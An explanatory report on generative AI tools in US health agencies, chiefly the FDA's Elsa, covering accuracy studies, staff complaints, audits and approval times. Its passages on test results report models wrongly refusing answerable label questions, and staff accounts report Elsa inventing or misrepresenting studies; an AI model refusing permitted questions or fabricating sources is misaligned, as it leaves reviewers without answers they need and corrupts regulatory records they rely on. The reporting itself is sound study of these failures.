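In September 2025 the US health department (HHS) made OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, available to its entire workforce, including staff at the FDA and at agencies that fund research, track disease and run public insurance. Deputy secretary Jim O'Neill told employees to be sceptical of the answers and to treat them as suggestions. The department has since changed which chatbots it offers, most visibly by withdrawing Claude in March 2026.

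A general chatbot is not tied to a particular step in a procedure. One employee may use it to shorten an email and another to outline the case for a new policy, so the department would have trouble identifying which decisions it had influenced. The September 2025 instructions barred employees from entering confidential commercial information covered by the Trade Secrets Act into ChatGPT. Much of a drug application is such information, so an FDA reviewer who wanted help with one had to use Elsa.

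### WISeR: AI in decisions about payment

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, is testing AI in a different kind of decision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in June 2025. CMS scheduled it to run from January 2026 to the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

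WISeR extends prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. Traditional Medicare had used this sparingly. WISeR applies to selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. All of them are already on the market, and WISeR does not change the rules on when Medicare covers them.

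Private technology companies carry out the reviews as contractors. A doctor in Ohio who wants to implant a nerve stimulator, for example, can send the patient's records to the contractor, whose software helps compare them with the coverage rules. The contractor then affirms that the service appears to meet the rules or declines to. Sending the records is voluntary, but if the doctor operates without doing so, the claim generally goes to medical review before Medicare pays.

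CMS does not allow the software to turn down a request by itself. A licensed clinician who works for the contractor must make any finding that the service fails the rules. The doctor can then add records and resubmit the request. If the doctor provides the service despite a negative finding, a separate company, the Medicare administrative contractor that processes claims in the region, formally denies the claim. The doctor or patient can then use Medicare's ordinary appeals.

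CMS pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. For illustration, if a stimulator cost $30,000 and the share were 10 percent, a refusal that stood would earn the company $3,000 before the adjustment, while an approval would earn it nothing. Resubmissions, appeals and the quality adjustment discourage wrongful refusals. They work less well when a patient gives up after the first refusal, because the saving then looks the same whether the treatment was wasteful or needed.

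No such payment depends on a drug reviewer's decision, and a refusal meets the FDA's goal date as well as an approval does. A contractor under WISeR has a direct financial reason to prefer one result, and it also chooses and adjusts the software that helps produce it. The requirement for a clinician is therefore effective only to the extent that the clinician has the time and freedom to disagree with the software.

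### AI in judging value for money

Health technology assessment comes between approving a medicine and paying for an individual patient's treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether a treatment's benefits justify its cost to the health service. If NICE recommends the diabetes tablet, the health service normally has to fund it for the patients the recommendation covers.

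Here too, much of the AI's work is reading. Under NICE's methods for clinical guidelines, reviewers can use machine learning to rank literature search results so that they see the studies most likely to be relevant first. Ranking saves the most time when reviewers stop before the end of the list, but they may then miss a study. NICE's August 2024 position statement covers a separate matter, the use of AI by companies and others that prepare evidence for NICE.

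NICE has considered going beyond this. An item carried by Pink Sheet's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments* reports that the institute wants to "reimagine" its evaluations with AI and that AI could be used "in the deliberation". The item describes an ambition, so it should not count as a deployment. Deliberation is when a committee decides what to make of uncertain evidence. For the tablet, members might have to judge whether a benefit seen over two years will last for twenty, which could decide whether the price looks reasonable. An LLM that lists the arguments could remind them of one they had overlooked, but it could also make a weak assumption look settled by stating it confidently.

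### How the designs compare

| System | What the AI does | Is use optional? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Explorer, EMA | Extracts information and searches past decisions | EMA offers it to assessors | F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.94 for extraction |
| AI@MPA toolbox, Sweden | Searches; REGULUS also processes documents and answers questions | Other agencies ask for access | 24 agencies use the toolbox |
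| ChatGPT, HHS | Drafts, summarises and answers general questions | Yes, for employees | HHS lists its uses of AI every year |
| WISeR, Medicare | Supports a finding on whether a service meets coverage rules | Doctors can skip the request but not the review | The law requires CMS to publish an evaluation |

Scientific Explorer has the best published accuracy figures and the most limited task. EMA could score it because a person can check every extract against its source. An open question to REGULUS or ChatGPT may have several acceptable answers, and a reviewer has to judge what the answer left out as well as what it got wrong. A test of WISeR could give the same records to independent doctors who have not seen the software's output. Agreement between the software and the clinician would be a poor test, because the clinician may have followed the software.

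Optional use also makes a tool's effect on speed harder to measure. Assessors who choose to use a search tool may have the most searching to do, or may already work fastest. Comparing their reviews with everyone else's would mix the tool's effect with those differences. An agency could measure the effect more reliably by introducing the tool in randomly chosen teams first and recording how long each stage of review took.

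## Tests of accuracy on regulatory work

Accuracy is easier to test than speed. Researchers give a model documents for which they already know the right answers, then count its mistakes. FDA scientists have published several such tests since 2025, and university groups have run others on the agency's public data. The tests covered tools other than Elsa, but some of those tools search documents in much the same way, so their mistakes suggest where Elsa might go wrong.

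### Answering questions from guidance

The FDA has published more than 2,700 guidance documents, which give sponsors and staff its current thinking on drug development. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieval-augmented generation could use them to answer questions. The team, from the FDA's drug centre and IBM, loaded 711 documents relevant to clinical reviewers into an IBM search tool. They tried five LLMs on ten questions and chose the best, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, for a larger test of 112 questions. An analyst wrote the questions and expected answers, and three clinical experts scored the tool's responses.

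| Type of question | Questions | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompted | 25 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Open-ended | 26 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Answer is a list | 26 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Answer is in a table | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Overall, 70 percent of the answers were fully correct, 17 percent were partly correct and 13 percent were wrong or irrelevant. Before the experts settled on a final score, their agreement was 0.55 on the kappa statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

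In 11 of the 15 worst answers, the tool had retrieved the wrong document, picked the wrong section or misread a table before the LLM wrote anything. Three more answers were poorly worded, and only one was a hallucination. According to the headline of Al-Faruque's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, the FDA claimed early on that Elsa cannot hallucinate when it works from a document library. But GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated while working from retrieved documents, and FDA staff have reported that Elsa invented studies. Even if the claim were true, it would rule out the fault in only one of those 15 answers.

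Newer models would probably do better. The team tried only one prompt, and gave the LLM little surrounding text because models in 2023 could take in less. But even a better LLM cannot answer from a document that the search failed to find. The tool cited the right document for 89 percent of questions, and Proestel and colleagues suggest using it to find documents that a person then reads.

### Extracting facts from drug labels

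Drug labels are convenient for testing accuracy because they are public and FDA scientists have already annotated many of them by hand. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test AskFDALabel, a tool from the FDA's toxicology research centre that runs on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. The LLM picks out the drug's name from the question, and an ordinary database query fetches the latest label. The LLM then looks for liver-related terms in three safety sections, and the tool applies fixed criteria to what it finds to classify whether the drug can injure the liver.

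The team compared the tool's classifications of 211 drugs with scientists' manual ones. The tool agreed on 153 of the 154 drugs that the scientists had linked to liver injury, and on 44 of the 57 that they had not. The one linked drug it missed was clotrimazole, probably because it had retrieved the label of a product applied to the skin.

When the team checked the 14 disagreements, they decided the tool had been right about seven. In four of those seven, the label had changed since the scientists read it. Ketamine's label, for instance, gained a subsection on liver injury in 2021. The corrected F1 score was 0.978, while the original counts give about 0.956. Correcting an outdated answer key is reasonable, but the team rechecked only the disagreements. If a label had gained a liver warning that the tool overlooked, the tool would still have matched the old key, so the recheck would have missed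 the error.

In another experiment, AskFDALabel listed the adverse events in 200 labels. Reviewers from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health took years to mark more than 26,000 terms in those labels, while the tool processed 200 drugs in 160 minutes. In a version of the test on the original label text, it found 83 percent of the terms counting only exact matches, and 94 percent when an LLM also accepted terms with a similar meaning. The LLM's matching was rather loose. In one example it accepted "injection site reaction" for "infusion-related reaction", although the first is usually local irritation and the second can affect the whole body and is sometimes dangerous.

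The results look much worse in *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels, built by university researchers and FDA scientists. The researchers gave ten LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the full label and asked for an answer with citations. On average, the models answered 53 percent of questions correctly when the answer lay in one section, and 40 percent when they had to combine two. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, accuracy on the one-section questions rose to about 80 percent. The models also did worse on longer labels, which is a concern because a drug application is far longer than any label.

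These scores probably understate the models' accuracy. An LLM graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human annotators' grades on a small sample. The published rates imply that the annotators accepted 12 of 19 one-section answers, while the LLM accepted only eight of those 12. If the LLM were that strict throughout, a score of 53 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 80 percent. Nineteen answers are too few to justify such a correction, but they are a good reason not to assume that the models got 47 percent of the answers wrong. The annotators were computer scientists and biomedical data scientists. Three FDA reviewers judged whether 50 draft questions were relevant to their work but did not set the standard for the answers.

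Xiong and colleagues also asked 3,935 questions that the label could not answer. Most models nearly always declined, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered 23 percent of them. The more cautious models tended to refuse questions that the label could answer. Across all ten models, the average rate of wrong refusals was 17 percent for questions about one section of the label and 28 percent for questions about two. Wrong refusals are also risky, because a reviewer who asks about liver injury and is told that the label contains nothing relevant may stop looking.

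The search results are relevant to Elsa because its 2025 version used embeddings, which match passages by meaning. In this test, one embedding model put the right passage first for 42 percent of one-section questions, compared with 56 percent for a standard keyword search and 58 percent for the two combined. Even when it returned ten passages, the combined search missed about a fifth of the evidence.

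One omission can also lead to many others. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, an LLM found 59 of the 60 pairs of medicine and disease that people had identified in the reports. It therefore missed every detail the researchers wanted about the remaining pair.

### Coding adverse events and judging their cause

After a product is approved, staff have to decide what kind of event each report about it describes and whether the product caused it. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 assign codes to 1,841 reports about medical devices that use AI. The model, which did not see the manufacturers' codes, chose a different event type (death, injury or malfunction) from the manufacturer's in 119 reports.

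Four human annotators then judged a sample of about 90 reports in which the model and the manufacturer disagreed on at least one code. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's event type 88 percent of the time and its description of the device problem 74 percent of the time. One report described a stroke patient who could not understand speech. She vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, while the equipment made it hard for staff to see her distress, and she later died. The manufacturer had coded the event as an injury, but GPT-4.1 coded it as a death, and all four annotators agreed with GPT-4.1.

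This is good evidence that an LLM can find miscoded reports. It does not give the model's overall error rate, because the annotators saw only disputed cases, which would not include reports that both sides had coded wrongly. The team also had LLMs judge all the reports. On event types, GPT-4.1 chose its own codes in 86 percent of the cases that were not ties, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose GPT-4.1's codes in only 67 percent. That gap may mean that GPT-4.1 is biased towards its own codes, although the two judges nearly agreed on device problems.

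Judging whether a drug caused an event is harder. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 55 cases from the FDA's adverse event database, with 337 drugs to assess in total. Three experts rated each drug on a standard scale that includes "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and the majority rating counted as the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 80 percent accuracy, while GPT-5.4 reached 69 percent with its best prompt. The experts rated 61 percent of the drugs "unlikely", so always giving that answer would have been 61 percent accurate.

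Even the best model rated only 28 percent of the "possible" cases correctly and downgraded 41 percent to "unlikely". This is a serious weakness for safety monitoring, because a new side effect often first appears as a possible link in a few incomplete reports. Ha and colleagues suggest using LLMs for a first sort and sending every case that the model rates "possible" to an expert, but this would miss the 41 percent that the model downgraded.

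The researchers ran each assessment five times, and the answers changed between runs even though the models were set to vary them as little as possible. Agreement between runs ranged from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.92, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 0.76 among the experts. So a model may be no less consistent than a group of experts, but a reviewer who runs it only once will not know whether a second run would give a different answer.

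Summaries of adverse events are harder to score than codes because there are many acceptable ways to write one. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, describes a study in which ChatGPT summarised drug labels. The summaries were readable and informative but needed careful checks for missing safety information.

### Checking a submission against the rules

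The closest published test of whether an LLM can check an application for completeness used trial protocols and statistical plans instead of applications. In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare these documents with the FDA's guidance on trial statistics, using 15 medicines and public health interventions. ChatGPT and another chatbot, Grok, then scored the output against a rubric. High scores from the model that produced the output are weak evidence that an agency reviewer would agree.

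The FDA could run a better test by giving a model old applications from its files, as they first arrived, and checking whether the model finds the omissions that led the agency to refuse some of them. Outsiders can't do this because the applications are confidential.

### REN Bench

The FDA has its own automated check, REN Bench, which compares LLM outputs with the agency's datasets. Nearly all the public information about it comes from a short description by Skadden, which lists it as part of the agency's internal governance. Skadden doesn't give the tasks, the size of the datasets, the pass mark or the scores, or say whether Elsa has to pass before the agency changes its model.

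Using the agency's own data is sensible, because a model that does well on medical exams may still do badly on a manufacturing report. How much a good score would mean depends on the source of the reference answers and the method of grading. If the reference answers come from past FDA reviews, REN Bench measures how closely a model reproduces earlier judgements, including any mistakes in them. If another LLM grades the model's answers, the scores may be too strict, as in FDARxBench, or too generous, as with the infusion reactions.

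A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful over time. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that developers may tune a model to a particular test and worsen its performance on other tasks and data. DHInsights describes a proposal for medical devices in which generative AI would take an exam, work under supervision for a trial period and be re-evaluated periodically. An agency could apply the same steps to a tool for its own reviewers.

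### What 98 percent accuracy means for redaction

The FDA's best-known accuracy figure is for AI-assisted redaction, which agency officials claim is 98 percent accurate. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) relays the claim but does not say what the 98 percent measures. When the public requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, FDA staff must black out trade secrets and other confidential commercial information before releasing them. The agency receives 12,000 requests a year, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*.

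Suppose it means that the tool handles each item correctly 98 percent of the time, and that errors are independent of one another. In a file that needs 200 redactions:

Expected errors = 200 × 0.02 = 4

Chance of no errors = 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

The average file would contain four errors, and only about 1.8 percent of such files would contain none. In practice errors tend to cluster. For example, a tool that fails to recognise a secret ingredient's code name may miss it on every page. The average would still be four, but more files would have no errors and a few would have many.

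The figure could also mean that 98 percent of files contain no errors at all, which would be much more impressive. Or it could be the share of words that the tool treats correctly, which could be almost worthless. If 2 percent of the words in a file are confidential, a program that blacks out nothing would also score 98 percent. The harm from an error also depends on its type. The agency can remove an unnecessary redaction after an appeal, but it cannot take back a trade secret once a competitor has read it.

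### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Whether an accurate tool saves time depends on how long its output takes to check. Say a task takes *m* minutes by hand and checking the tool's answer takes *c* minutes. In a share *e* of cases the answer fails the check, and the person has to do the whole task by hand. If the tool itself takes almost no time, then:

Average time with the tool = c + e × m

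The tool saves time only if c, the time needed to check an answer, is less than (1 − e) × m, where e is the share of bad answers and m is the time needed to find an answer unaided. In the guidance test, 30 percent of answers were wrong or incomplete. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to find an answer unaided, the break-even point is about seven minutes of checking. A reviewer who can confirm the answer in three minutes by opening the cited page spends six minutes on average and saves four. If the check takes eight minutes, perhaps because the answer draws on several documents, the average is 11 minutes, which is longer than working without the tool. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer notices every bad answer.

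Omissions take the longest to check for. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to read a file and another hour to redact it. Checking only the tool's redactions might take half an hour, but it would reveal only the unnecessary ones. To find a secret that the tool missed, the lawyer has to read the whole file, so a full check still takes about four hours and the tool saves less than one. Similarly, finding the third liver patient in the diabetes tablet case means going back through the laboratory data.

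Officials say AI lets the agency process information requests "85% more efficiently", according to Eglovitch. If that means 85 percent more requests in the same working hours, the time per request has fallen by about 46 percent. That saving would be hard to achieve if lawyers still read every page in full, unless much of it comes from other steps, such as sorting requests.

### Judgements without an answer key

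Most of these tests measure how well a tool identifies what a document contains, but reviewers also have to decide how much to trust the document. Steven Musser warned that a tool might count a hundred papers against three without weighing their quality. An extraction test would not detect this error, because the tool could classify all 103 papers correctly and get a perfect score, yet still mislead the reviewer.

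One could test this by giving a model studies whose quality experts had already rated, but experts don't always agree on what such evidence shows. In *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, researchers used ChatGPT to help work out a safe daily exposure to the chemical acetyl tributyl citrate. They attribute some of the variation in its output to the task itself, because experts can reach different conclusions that are all scientifically defensible.

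The final judgement on a drug has the same difficulty. If the diabetes tablet lowers blood sugar well but may seriously injure the liver in one patient in 600, the decision depends on how good the other treatments are, whether doctors can detect the injury early and how much risk patients would accept. A test could compare a model's recommendations with the FDA's past decisions, but a mismatch would not show whether the model or the FDA was wrong.

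An answer key can also contain the mistakes of the people who wrote it. Suppose the reviewers of an older diabetes drug overlooked a patient with liver injury, and the agency now uses their review to test a model. The model would score higher if it also overlooked the patient, because finding the patient would count as a false alarm.

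## What staff and auditors have reported

Researchers chose the tasks for the accuracy tests, but FDA staff used Elsa on their own work, and some told reporters how it went. Most of these accounts date from the tool's first two months, and most are anonymous. Auditors have since examined the FDA's technology planning and the use of chatbots in the US veterans' health system.

### First impressions, June 2025

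Two days after the launch, Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported interviews with several FDA officials who feared reprisals if named. One reviewer, who was pleased, had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them, compared them with international technical standards and then checked the answers, finding "two minor mistakes". The reviewer didn't give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown.

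Two senior officials were less impressed, saying Elsa named Robert Califf as the current commissioner and Stacy Amin as chief counsel. The reviewer blamed such errors on the model's training data, which ended in April 2024. That explains the error about Califf, who was still commissioner then, but Amin had left the agency in 2021, so newer training data would not necessarily have fixed that mistake.

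When asked who Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was, Elsa did not identify him as the health secretary, but it said that his public statements on vaccines conflicted with established scientific consensus. One official doubted that the administration would like such answers. The exchange shows that an LLM's answers can reflect positions from its training that differ from those of the agency's leaders, though it had no bearing on any drug.

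The case for Elsa also rested on anecdotes. In the launch video, Commissioner Makary said a reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. That reviewer is also anonymous, and the account comes secondhand from an official with a stake in the launch.

Other early accounts were harsher. According to BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, employees told STAT that the agency had rushed Elsa's launch and that the tool struggled with simple tasks and saved them little time. BioSpace's own source, who had not worked on Elsa, had only "heard that it was nowhere near ready to launch".

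### CNN's six employees

The best-known complaints come from a CNN article by Sarah Owermohle, published on 23 July 2025, for which she spoke to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it made up studies. The two groups may overlap.

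The employees also said Elsa misrepresented research. This can be harder to catch than an invented study, because the reference is real and the reviewer has to read the paper to notice. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", one employee said. Another, whom Futurism quotes, complained of wasting "a lot of extra time" on the vigilance Elsa required, apparently more time than the tool saved.

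Elsa also couldn't open many of the documents that reviewers needed, according to a CNN summary carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). Reviewers couldn't use it to find out how many times a company had applied for FDA approval. The reviewer who praised Elsa in June had avoided this limit by uploading the reports. Uploading works much less well for questions about a company's whole history with the agency than for questions about a single report.

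The agency's leaders had already begun to qualify their claims. At a conference in June, chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh said of Elsa's work on documents that "it can't hallucinate". He later told Al-Faruque that he meant document libraries, where the system had to cite its sources, and that in ordinary chat Elsa could hallucinate like any other model. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that he made the same admission to CNN for its July article, saying Elsa was "no different" from many other models.

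Makary responded that staff didn't have to use Elsa. He had earlier said that it would revolutionise approvals, but according to NOTUS he now told CNN that most staff used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings. This was a more modest claim, but an invented reference does damage when staff are looking for studies.

NOTUS ran its own interviews about a week after CNN. Environmental Health News summarises them in *New AI tool at FDA faces trust issues and tech growing pains*. Staff described broken links and citations of non-existent studies, and distrusted the way leaders presented the tool. Both critics and supporters saw long-term potential in the tool. The interviews give CNN's account some support, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

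### How common the invented studies were

Several employees said that Elsa invented studies, and Walsh accepted that it could happen, so there is little reason to doubt them. Their accounts can't establish how often it happened.

In June 2025 Walsh put the number of weekly users at about 6,000. Suppose each of them asked ten questions a week:

Invented studies per week = 6,000 × 10 × share of answers that cite one

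Staff would receive 60 answers a week citing an invented study if the rate were one in a thousand, and 3,000 if it were one in twenty. Reporters could have found three employees with the same complaint at either rate. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, but fear of reprisals keeps others quiet, so it isn't clear which way the sample is skewed.

All these complaints predate Elsa 4.0 by at least nine months and concern a tool with a different main model. The connection to HALO should help with the missing documents, and stored web pages should help with outdated answers, but neither prevents a model from misdescribing a study it has found. The new model was not necessarily better, since at least one employee preferred the old one.

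Walsh said in 2026 that more than 80 percent of staff regularly used generative AI, up from about 1 percent in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Staff may be using it more because it has improved, or because managers encourage it and colleagues use it habitually. A survey asking randomly chosen reviewers what they found the last time they checked an answer would reveal more about the current version than adoption figures or further anonymous interviews.

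### False references that reached print

Walsh also argued in June 2025 that work at the FDA passes through several layers of staff, so the agency was unlikely to publish anything that many people had not reviewed. That is a fair description of drug review, where supervisors read the work of each discipline. But other parts of government have published official health documents with false references.

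In May 2025 the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by Kennedy, issued a report that cited studies that do not exist. Whatever checks the report went through failed to catch the false citations. Slashdot's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* includes Gizmodo's brief account of the case.

AI's involvement is an inference, though a reasonable one. LLMs often produce plausible references to papers that don't exist, but people also garble references and occasionally make them up. The Washington Post reported at the time that some of the report's links contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. This is good evidence that someone used such software to gather references, but it does not show that a model wrote the report's conclusions. The FDA launched Elsa only after the report appeared, and the commission was not reviewing a medicine, so the case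 provides little evidence about Elsa.

A later dispute concerned HHS notices inviting grant applications. Techdirt blamed AI in its headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), but that is a commentator's wording, and a court can object to a citation of a non-existent study without deciding what produced the citation.

In drug review, the sponsor provides an extra check, mainly against errors that hurt its application. A company that received a complete response letter citing an invented study would object at once, but it would have much less reason to question an invented study that made its drug look safer.

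### The FDA's plans for its technology

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In GAO's *Strategic Plan* (GAO-27-108743), published on 18 November 2026, auditors compared the FDA's planning documents for information technology with eight leading practices. The documents fully met six, including setting performance measures and making clear who was responsible for meeting the goals.

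The FDA fell short on the other two because it had not fully documented how it would monitor its efforts to overcome the main obstacles, or how its major investments served its goals. One of those obstacles is adopting AI for better data sharing, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The FDA tracked it only indirectly, through measures tied to broader goals. An agency that works this way might record progress because it met its target for electronic submissions, even if its reviewers still couldn't get a reliable answer from those submissions.

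MeriTalk reports that the FDA expects to spend about $2.8 billion on 17 major technology investments between fiscal years 2020 and 2027. The agency had fully documented how nine of them supported its strategy.

GAO also examined five large investments more closely. The FDA had performance measures for all five and tracked the results, but it could not show that it used the results to manage one of them. HHS agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to track the obstacles directly.

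The audit covers plans and performance measures, so it neither supports nor contradicts employees' complaints about Elsa. An agency could follow all eight practices and still run a tool that invents studies. But if the FDA does not measure its adoption of AI directly, its planning documents probably won't show whether Elsa is improving.

### Chatbots in veterans' medical records

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. It does not approve drugs, but its staff use general chatbots for much the same reading and drafting as FDA reviewers do. On 11 June 2026 the department's inspector general (VA OIG), an internal watchdog, published *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

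The review covers two tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste in a patient's information with a prompt, and the tool drafts a note or a summary. VA had no way to measure how widely they did this, so the inspectors examined an internal application where staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

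These numbers describe what staff chose to share, not how often they used AI. The inspectors also counted active users on two discussion sites about AI, 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some outlets then reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) traces that figure, probably correctly, to someone adding the two counts. Some people may have used both sites, and people who discuss chatbots don't necessarily use them for patient care.

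VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes something new, such as an entry in a medical record. VA already treated a similar tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as "high-impact", a label that requires testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. VA had not given the chatbots this label, although most of the shared clinical prompts were for similar tasks.

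Elsa's own notices, as Al-Faruque described them in June 2025, also relied on staff to verify its responses, and presented it as an assistive tool rather than a "decision maker". Such a warning is sensible, but the agency cannot learn from it how many staff follow it or what they find.

The inspectors then searched VA's system for reporting errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI, and staff might file an incident under what happened to the patient without recording that a chatbot had drafted the note. VA also could not tell afterwards which records had been written with AI, so if a model regularly left out drug allergies, investigators could not pull up its notes and look for the pattern.

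The inspectors had no error figures from VA, so they cited a published study of AI-written clinical notes. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent, and 44 percent of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate at VA could be higher or lower, because it depends on the prompts and on how carefully clinicians check the drafts.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used prompts that they had tested and peers had reviewed, and they checked the output against the source material. This procedure was stricter than the one VA had set for clinicians, who could share prompts that nobody had evaluated.

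An advisory memo from the inspectors in January had already prompted VA's patient safety centre to plan to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise AI's part in an incident. The department accepted the three recommendations in the June report, one only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. According to Bureaucracy Times, the under secretary who signed that response has since resigned.

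### Drug decisions

None of these staff accounts or audits identifies a drug that the FDA approved or refused because of an AI error. CNN's sources described false answers they had noticed, and someone who notices an invented study can keep it out of the review.

Such accounts are much less likely to include errors that nobody noticed. If Elsa had left the third liver patient out of a summary and the reviewer had accepted the summary, the reviewer would have had nothing to report to CNN. Outsiders may not find out either. In Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*, lawyers who represent companies before the agency said they were looking for AI errors in FDA documents, but wondered whether they would know if AI had influenced a decision.

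## Approval times before and after the tools arrived

The FDA's approval records so far show no clear gain in review speed since the agency launched Elsa in June 2025. Median approval times stayed where they had been for years, and one analyst counted more missed goal dates just after the launch than before it. But most of these figures come from reviews that began before anyone at the agency had Elsa.

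### The FDA's own figures

The FDA's user-fee report for fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, gives a median time from receipt to approval of 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones. The priority median has been 8.0 months every year since fiscal 2021. The standard median has been 11.9 or 12.0 months since fiscal 2020, except in 2023, when it rose to 15.0 months as many applications had three-month extensions.

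These medians match the review periods for novel drugs because teams tend to finish close to the goal date. Of the 11 novel priority products that the agency both received and approved in fiscal 2025, nine took between 7.6 and 8.0 months. If a team finishes its analysis three weeks early but the approval letter goes out near the goal date, the median won't reflect the time saved.

The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. For those received in fiscal 2025, it was meeting eight of ten when the year ended. It was behind on priority applications for drugs that are not novel and on resubmitted requests to add a new use to an approved drug, in each case because of a single late decision. The fiscal 2025 results, both good and bad, are preliminary. For example, the agency reported that all its decisions on standard applications for novel products were on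 time, but it had decided only four of 30.

The agency blamed the missed review goals on unusually high staff turnover. It said the remaining staff had tried to cover the work but could not finish every review on time, and it did not mention AI in that explanation.

Working hours are a more direct measure than approval dates, and they rose slightly. An application for a novel product took 7,849 staff hours on average, up from 7,718 in the previous report. But each figure is a three-year average, and Elsa was available for only the last four of the 36 months in the newer one. Even if the tool had cut hours by 20 percent throughout those four months, the average would have fallen by only about 2 percent:

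0.20 × 4/36 ≈ 0.022

Ordinary variation between applications could easily hide a change of that size.

### Why outside counts disagree

The news site Endpoints examined all 53 novel drugs and biologics it counted as approved in 2025. Only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted them for review, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), a summary by The FDA Group, a consultancy that is not part of the agency. In both cases the agency had extended the review to assess new data. More than 20 took eight months or less. Silverman (2026) also reported in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* that median review times in 2025 matched the user-fee goals.

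In the third quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after Elsa's launch, the FDA's approval rate was 73 percent, down from about 87 percent in earlier quarters, and the agency missed 11 percent of its goal dates, up from an average of 4 percent. These figures come from the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025).

| Count | Period | What it covers | Result |
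|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Applications received in fiscal 2025, as of 30 September 2025 | Approvals and rejections, by type of application | Eight of ten goals met so far |
| Endpoints | Approvals in calendar 2025 | 53 novel products, approvals only | Two took more than 12 months |
| RBC | July to September 2025 | Approvals, rejections and missed dates | 73 percent approved, 11 percent missed |

All three results can be true. Endpoints looked only at approved drugs. If the diabetes tablet had a goal date in September 2025 and the FDA didn't approve it until February 2026, RBC would record a missed date, but the tablet would not be on Endpoints' list for 2025. Twelve months from acceptance is also a lenient test. A standard review is due ten months after the filing period, so a drug could be almost two months late and still pass.

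RBC's approval rate understates punctuality, because a rejection can also meet the goal date. Rejections made up another 15 percent of its third-quarter total, and the three shares add up to 99 percent, so they seem to describe the same set of decisions. If the rejections were on time, about 88 percent of the quarter's decisions met their goal dates, just under the agency's 90 percent target. The same calculation gives about 96 percent for the earlier quarters, so punctuality got worse, but by less than the fall in approvals suggests.

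Rejections account for nearly half of that decline. Manufacturing and facility problems, which faster document review can't fix, led to about 40 percent of complete response letters in 2025, up from about 29 percent in 2024. RBC linked several of those letters to a single Novo Nordisk plant in Indiana.

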